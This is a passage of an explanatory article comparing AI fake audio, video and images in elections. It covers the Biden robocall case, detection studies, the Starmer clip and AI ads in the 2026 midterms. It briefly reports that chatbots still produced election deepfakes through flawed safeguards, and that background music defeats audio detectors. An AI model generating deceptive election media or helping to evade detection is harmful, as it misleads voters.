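Misleading robocalls are older than voice cloning. In 2020 Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman used one, without AI, to frighten people out of voting by mail. A court later found that they had violated the civil rights of Black voters, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which helped bring the case. In New Hampshire, neither the false caller ID nor the lie about saving a vote needed AI, and a skilled impersonator could have read Kramer's script.

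The clone made the impersonation cheap and quick, and it probably got more people to listen. In September 2023, Kramer had sent 300 likely Republican voters in South Carolina a poll in a clone of Senator Lindsey Graham's voice. He claimed that it drew four times the response of a generic automated voice. But the test was small, he was selling such calls at the time, and answering a poll is much easier than giving up a vote.

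A familiar voice can also work against the forger. Biden's name gave the message authority, but his supporters knew enough about him to find it strange that he would tell them not to vote. Kramer might have fooled more people with a routine notice about a changed polling place, read in an unknown official's voice.

### The legal aftermath

On 8 February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices in phone calls apply to AI-generated voices. A caller may still use a cloned voice in a call to a home phone if the person called has agreed in advance or an exemption applies.

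In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or $2,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified. His offence was falsifying the caller ID, but the commission also cited his use of AI as a reason for a heavier penalty. He has refused to pay. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024, half what the FCC had first sought, according to WBUR (2024).

The state tried Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him of all of them in June 2025. According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), the defence argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a straw poll that the DNC had not approved. On the impersonation charges, it argued that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the message never gave his name.

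The acquittal is not evidence that the call had no effect. New Hampshire's law forbids "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter" someone from voting by deception, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had stayed at home.

The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call had meanwhile sued Kramer and the three companies. The companies settled, and Kramer never appeared in court. On 21 November 2025 a federal judge ended the case with a default judgment that awarded the three voters $7,500 each and barred Kramer from similar conduct nationwide. Kramer said he would not pay this either, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

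In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge treated the call as an unlawful attempt to intimidate voters. The Voting Rights Act forbids such attempts whether or not they succeed, so the defendant's loss in court does not show that the call kept voters home. The three people who won damages had all voted.

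## How does fake audio compare with fake video and images?

The Slovak recording and the Biden robocall cannot show whether fake audio is more dangerous than fake video, because nobody released a video version of either. To compare the formats, researchers have to present the same fake in more than one format. In the best such experiments, people found fake audio harder to detect than fake video, as the experts had said, but the researchers made their videos with tools from 2023 or earlier. Experiments on persuasion have found little difference between the formats.

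### Detection by ear and eye

The most quoted detection rate for fake audio, 73%, comes from *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), in which 529 people listened to real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. Those who judged one clip at a time heard 20 clips, about half of them fake. They caught 73% of the fakes and correctly identified 68% of the real clips. Other participants heard a real and a fake version of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86% of the time, but voters rarely have a real version to compare. Hearing five labelled fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

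At face value, the 73% for audio and a figure of just over half for video suggest that fake audio is easier to detect, because a higher score means that more people answered correctly, yet writers often pair the two to show the opposite. The two numbers also measure different things. The 73% is the share of fakes that listeners caught, while their score for all clips, real and fake, was 70%. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports one low figure for video, an overall accuracy of 51%, from an experiment with only 94 participants. The experiment used 25 fake videos and four real ones, so a viewer who answered "fake" every time would have scored 86%.

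Separate studies differ in too many other ways for their results to be used to rank the formats. Mai and colleagues used clips of a few seconds, with one unfamiliar woman's voice in each language. Several of the video studies used face swaps, which test whether people notice a visual flaw. To isolate the effect of the format, an experimenter has to keep the speaker, the words and the instructions the same across formats.

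Groh and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 participants. They used 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, and randomly presented each as a transcript, an audio clip or a video. In the first experiment, actors imitated the presidents in the fakes. In the third, a text-to-speech program trained on the presidents' voices spoke the fabricated lines. In the fifth, the researchers asked participants what came to mind, without asking about fakes, and counted how many voiced suspicion.

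| Format | Correct answers, actors' voices | Correct answers, synthetic voices | Fakes suspected without prompting | Real clips suspected without prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| Audio only | 81% | 65% | 13% | 9% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32% | 6% |

Video was easier to judge than audio each time, which supports Shirin Anlen's view that a face gives people more to inspect. The gap was modest when people were looking for fakes, at five points with actors and nine with synthetic voices, but much wider when nobody had asked them to look. Listeners then suspected fake recordings only slightly more often than real ones, while viewers suspected fake videos about five times as often as real ones. Most voters encounter fakes without warning, so this is the best experimental evidence that fake audio is harder to detect than fake video, although it comes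 from only 200 people and one set of speeches.

The fourth experiment suggests that the ranking could reverse. Groh and colleagues dubbed an actor's voice over genuine footage, so the picture had no flaws. People identified the actor about 85% of the time from the sound alone, but only about 75% of the time when they could also see the footage. Although visible flaws can expose a fake, a fake voice is more believable with a flawless picture than on its own. Many of the visible flaws in generated video have disappeared since 2023, so fake video may now be as hard to detect as fake audio, or harder. No one appears to have repeated the comparison with current tools.

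Cloned voices have improved too. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the service used to make the Biden robocall. One group of 300 listeners judged single clips and correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would have scored 50%. A second group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They said yes about 80% of the time for a real voice and its clone, but rarely for two different people who sounded alike.

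The 61% in Barrington and colleagues' study is lower than the 73% in Mai and colleagues', but better cloning is only one possible reason. Mai's listeners heard the same voice repeatedly, while Barrington's heard many different speakers. Barrington and colleagues also found that longer clips were easier to judge, and their clips averaged about five seconds, compared with 40 for the Biden robocall. Their listeners did not know the speakers, so they could not notice a phrase the person would never use. The result therefore applies better to a cloned county official than to a cloned president. The study included no videos, so it can't be used to rank the formats.

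*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners tended to label cloned voices as human. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training did not help people tell AI speech from real speech. Fake still images may be harder to detect than either fake audio or video. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people could only guess which portraits were AI-generated. But those portraits showed strangers, and a voter looking at a fake picture of a candidate can also ask whether the scene is plausible.

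### Detection by software

Tests of detection software do not clearly rank the three formats either. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. They scored detectors by AUC, which measures how well a detector separates fakes from real items (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Free detectors had scored close to 1 on older academic collections, but on this material their AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images.

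Those percentages mostly show that detectors for all three formats had dropped to roughly the level of guessing, so they are a poor basis for ranking the formats. The scores Chandra and colleagues list for each of the three video detectors also imply an average fall of about 41%, not 50%.

The best commercial detectors did better, especially on audio, where their accuracy was 89%, compared with 82% for images and 78% for video. The audio result seems to contradict the experts, but the team's labelling method inflates it. When the team could not trace a recording to its source, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Fakes that fooled the detectors were therefore more likely to be left out of the test.

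Forgers can also make fake audio harder to detect by adding background music. Audio detectors that Chandra and colleagues had retrained on the new material were 18% less accurate on clips with background music and missed many more fakes.

The Brennan Center, a US policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

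### Debunking the Keir Starmer clip

On 8 October 2023, as the British Labour Party's conference opened in Liverpool, a pseudonymous account on X posted a recording in which the party's leader, Keir Starmer, seemed to swear at an aide. It had more than 1.5 million views within three days.

Two Conservatives, the MP Simon Clarke and the security minister Tom Tugendhat, quickly and publicly called the clip a fake, even though Starmer was their main opponent. The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear* reported that private and government analysis had debunked the clip.

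The technical evidence was weaker than that suggests. The private analysis came from Reality Defender, a detection company, which had only a copy of a copy and rated it 75% likely to be manipulated. Its chief executive said the company never gives a definitive verdict. The Record gave no details of the government's analysis. Tugendhat did not reply when Full Fact asked what his own assessment was based on.

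Experts disagreed about how much they could tell from the clip. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, told The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet, that the voice stayed flat while the words grew angry. The Ferret concluded that the clip was probably AI-generated. But the audio producer Mike Russell found no AI glitches, and some of his tests suggested the recording was real. He told Full Fact it was "impossible to confirm 100%" either way. Full Fact, a charity, could not say whether AI, an editor or an impersonator had produced the clip (*No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer supposedly swearing*, 2023). It based its verdict largely on the posting account's record of unsupported claims about Starmer.

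A second clip from the same account, in which a voice presented as Starmer's says he hates Liverpool, circulated again before Labour's 2025 conference, when he was prime minister. One post on X had more than 270,000 views and one on TikTok had more than 240,000, according to Full Fact's *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool*. Two years after the clip first appeared, the charity still could not say how it was made.

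The case supports the claim that audio can be very hard to disprove by analysing the sound. It is less clear that audio is harder to debunk than video, because fact-checkers also rely on the source, the context and denials. Old fake videos and images can also recirculate. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to debunk comparable fakes in each format.

### The same false message in different formats

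In autumn 2020 the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether format changes what people believe. They showed a representative sample of 5,724 Americans a social media feed that mixed real stories with an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, the fake deceived 42% of those who watched it, 44% of those who heard it and 42% of those who read it. Video made people think slightly worse of Warren than the other formats did, but it was no more provocative than an ordinary attack ad.

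Mai and colleagues note that actors, not AI, produced the fake speech in this research. A social media feed is also very different from a phone call. Still, the experiment does not support Microsoft's claim that audio has more impact on audiences than video.

Other experiments mostly find video more convincing or find no difference. Groh and colleagues cite one in which people found false stories more credible as video than as text or read aloud, and another in which a deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than its text alone. In *Unmasking Illusions*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2024) describe a third in which people were more likely to fall for and share deepfake videos than fake audio.

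Barari, Lucas and Munger also found that sensational fakes were easier to spot. In a second test, 89% of people spotted a fake of Trump resigning, but only 21% spotted a fake of Hillary Clinton making a routine statement. The more damaging a forged secret confession is, therefore, the fewer people may believe it.

People can doubt even a genuine hot-mic recording. The test included real footage of Barack Obama telling Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, what he might do after his re-election. Half of Republicans thought it was authentic, but only 20% of Democrats did. Participants in Groh and colleagues' study also misjudged this clip more often than any other real one.

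### What researchers counted in elections

The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a US policy institute, counted 133 deepfakes in 30 countries from September 2023. In GMF's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, AI-generated audio appears in 69% of cases, video in 55% and images in 20%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because 44% of cases combined media, mostly audio with video.

If every mixed case combined audio and video, 25% of cases were audio alone (69 minus 44) and 11% were video alone (55 minus 44). Fake audio without AI video would then be more than twice as common as AI video that was silent or used a real voice, but fakes with AI video would outnumber these audio-only fakes by 55 to 25. Much of audio's lead comes from fake videos of people speaking, which usually need a fake voice.

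Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, found almost the reverse. Their 231 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election consist of 169 images (73%), 38 videos (16%) and 24 audio items (10%). The number of standalone audio recordings may be even smaller, because the researchers count a video with sound as both video and audio.

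GMF's *Spitting Images* included a fake only if it had attracted media coverage or a fact-check, and counted a campaign of similar fakes as one case. A recording that nobody can verify makes a better news story than another AI picture of Trump, so these rules probably favour audio, as Witness's choice of hard cases did.

Postiglione and colleagues counted individual items on social media, where images are easy to produce in bulk. Of their 231 items, 149 appeared on six days in August 2024. The researchers included only material from May to December that was still online, which excluded the Biden robocall, and could not see private messages. GMF found that many of its cases first spread through WhatsApp groups.

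India's 2024 election shows how comparisons between formats can depend on how fakes are classified. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which checks clips the public sends it on WhatsApp, received mostly videos and did not accept images. In ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections*, the unit reports many videos in which only the voice was synthetic. A researcher could count these as audio fakes, because AI made the sound, or as video fakes, because people watched them as videos. The unit also found AI speech harder for its tools to identify.

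IPIE's wider survey, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), does not settle the question because its headline results do not separate audio from video or images. It covers 215 incidents and finds at least one in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive national elections. It classes 69% of the incidents as having been described as harmful, but that figure does not measure lost votes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, warns that focusing on deception misses much of what campaigns do with AI, including promotional material not meant to be mistaken for real.

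### The 2026 US midterms

The most prominent AI fakes in the campaign for the midterms of 3 November 2026 were video advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May. By September it had found at least 164, with spending of just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In October the count reached 220 ads, with spending of more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads, according to Deck's post-election article *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

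Campaigns paid these sums to promote ads that used AI, not all of which were deepfakes, though some plainly were. An ad from a group called Citizens for Sanity showed a lifelike fake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, declaring that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist", according to PolitiFact. Another ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Fake images were also easy to make. The Brennan Center retested chatbots in October and still found significant flaws in their safeguards.

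Cloned voices may still have been in use after the shift to video. The Wesleyan researchers looked for news reports, AI disclaimers and AI visuals, so they could easily have missed a cloned voice over ordinary footage, and they did not monitor phone calls.

Voice clones have a clearer record in fraud than in elections. Mai and colleagues cite the head of a British company who lost $220,000 in 2019 to a fake of his manager's voice. A scammer can profit from deceiving one person, but a forger who wants to change an election usually has to influence hundreds or thousands.

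NPR's post-election assessment was that *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, but that doesn't show the fakes had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI after heavy losses.

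The ads may also have weakened public trust. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios before the election that Americans were losing faith that institutions would tell them what is true, and that AI was making this worse (Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026)).

### Was there much effect to compare?

Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections in every format. Voters have long-standing loyalties, they see far more political material than they can absorb, and they choose whom to trust. A more realistic fake does little to overcome any of this. Campaigns struggle to persuade people even with genuine material, despite spending more than $15 billion in the 2024 US cycle.

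Strong evidence suggests that political messages have little effect on voters on average. A review of 40 field experiments, with nine new ones, estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Another team ran an eight-month social media campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters and found only small effects on turnout. A third team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in turnout or in opinions of the candidates. If the average effect of political messages is this close to zero, the difference between fake audio and fake video is probably too small to see in a national result.

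In *Countdown to the Midterms* (2025), Isabel Linzer and Tim Harper accept that 2024 brought no catastrophe but write that this success "should not be mistaken for stability." The Munich Security Conference likewise expects the risks to grow as AI tools become more persuasive and the public pays less attention to political information.

A better reply to Simon and Altay is that the field experiments mostly measure attempts to change people's opinions of candidates in general elections, where party loyalty is strong. A false message about when, where or whether to vote can work without changing anyone's opinion. Their evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a fake recording could win over voters nationwide, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a robocall could mislead people about voting in a close local race.
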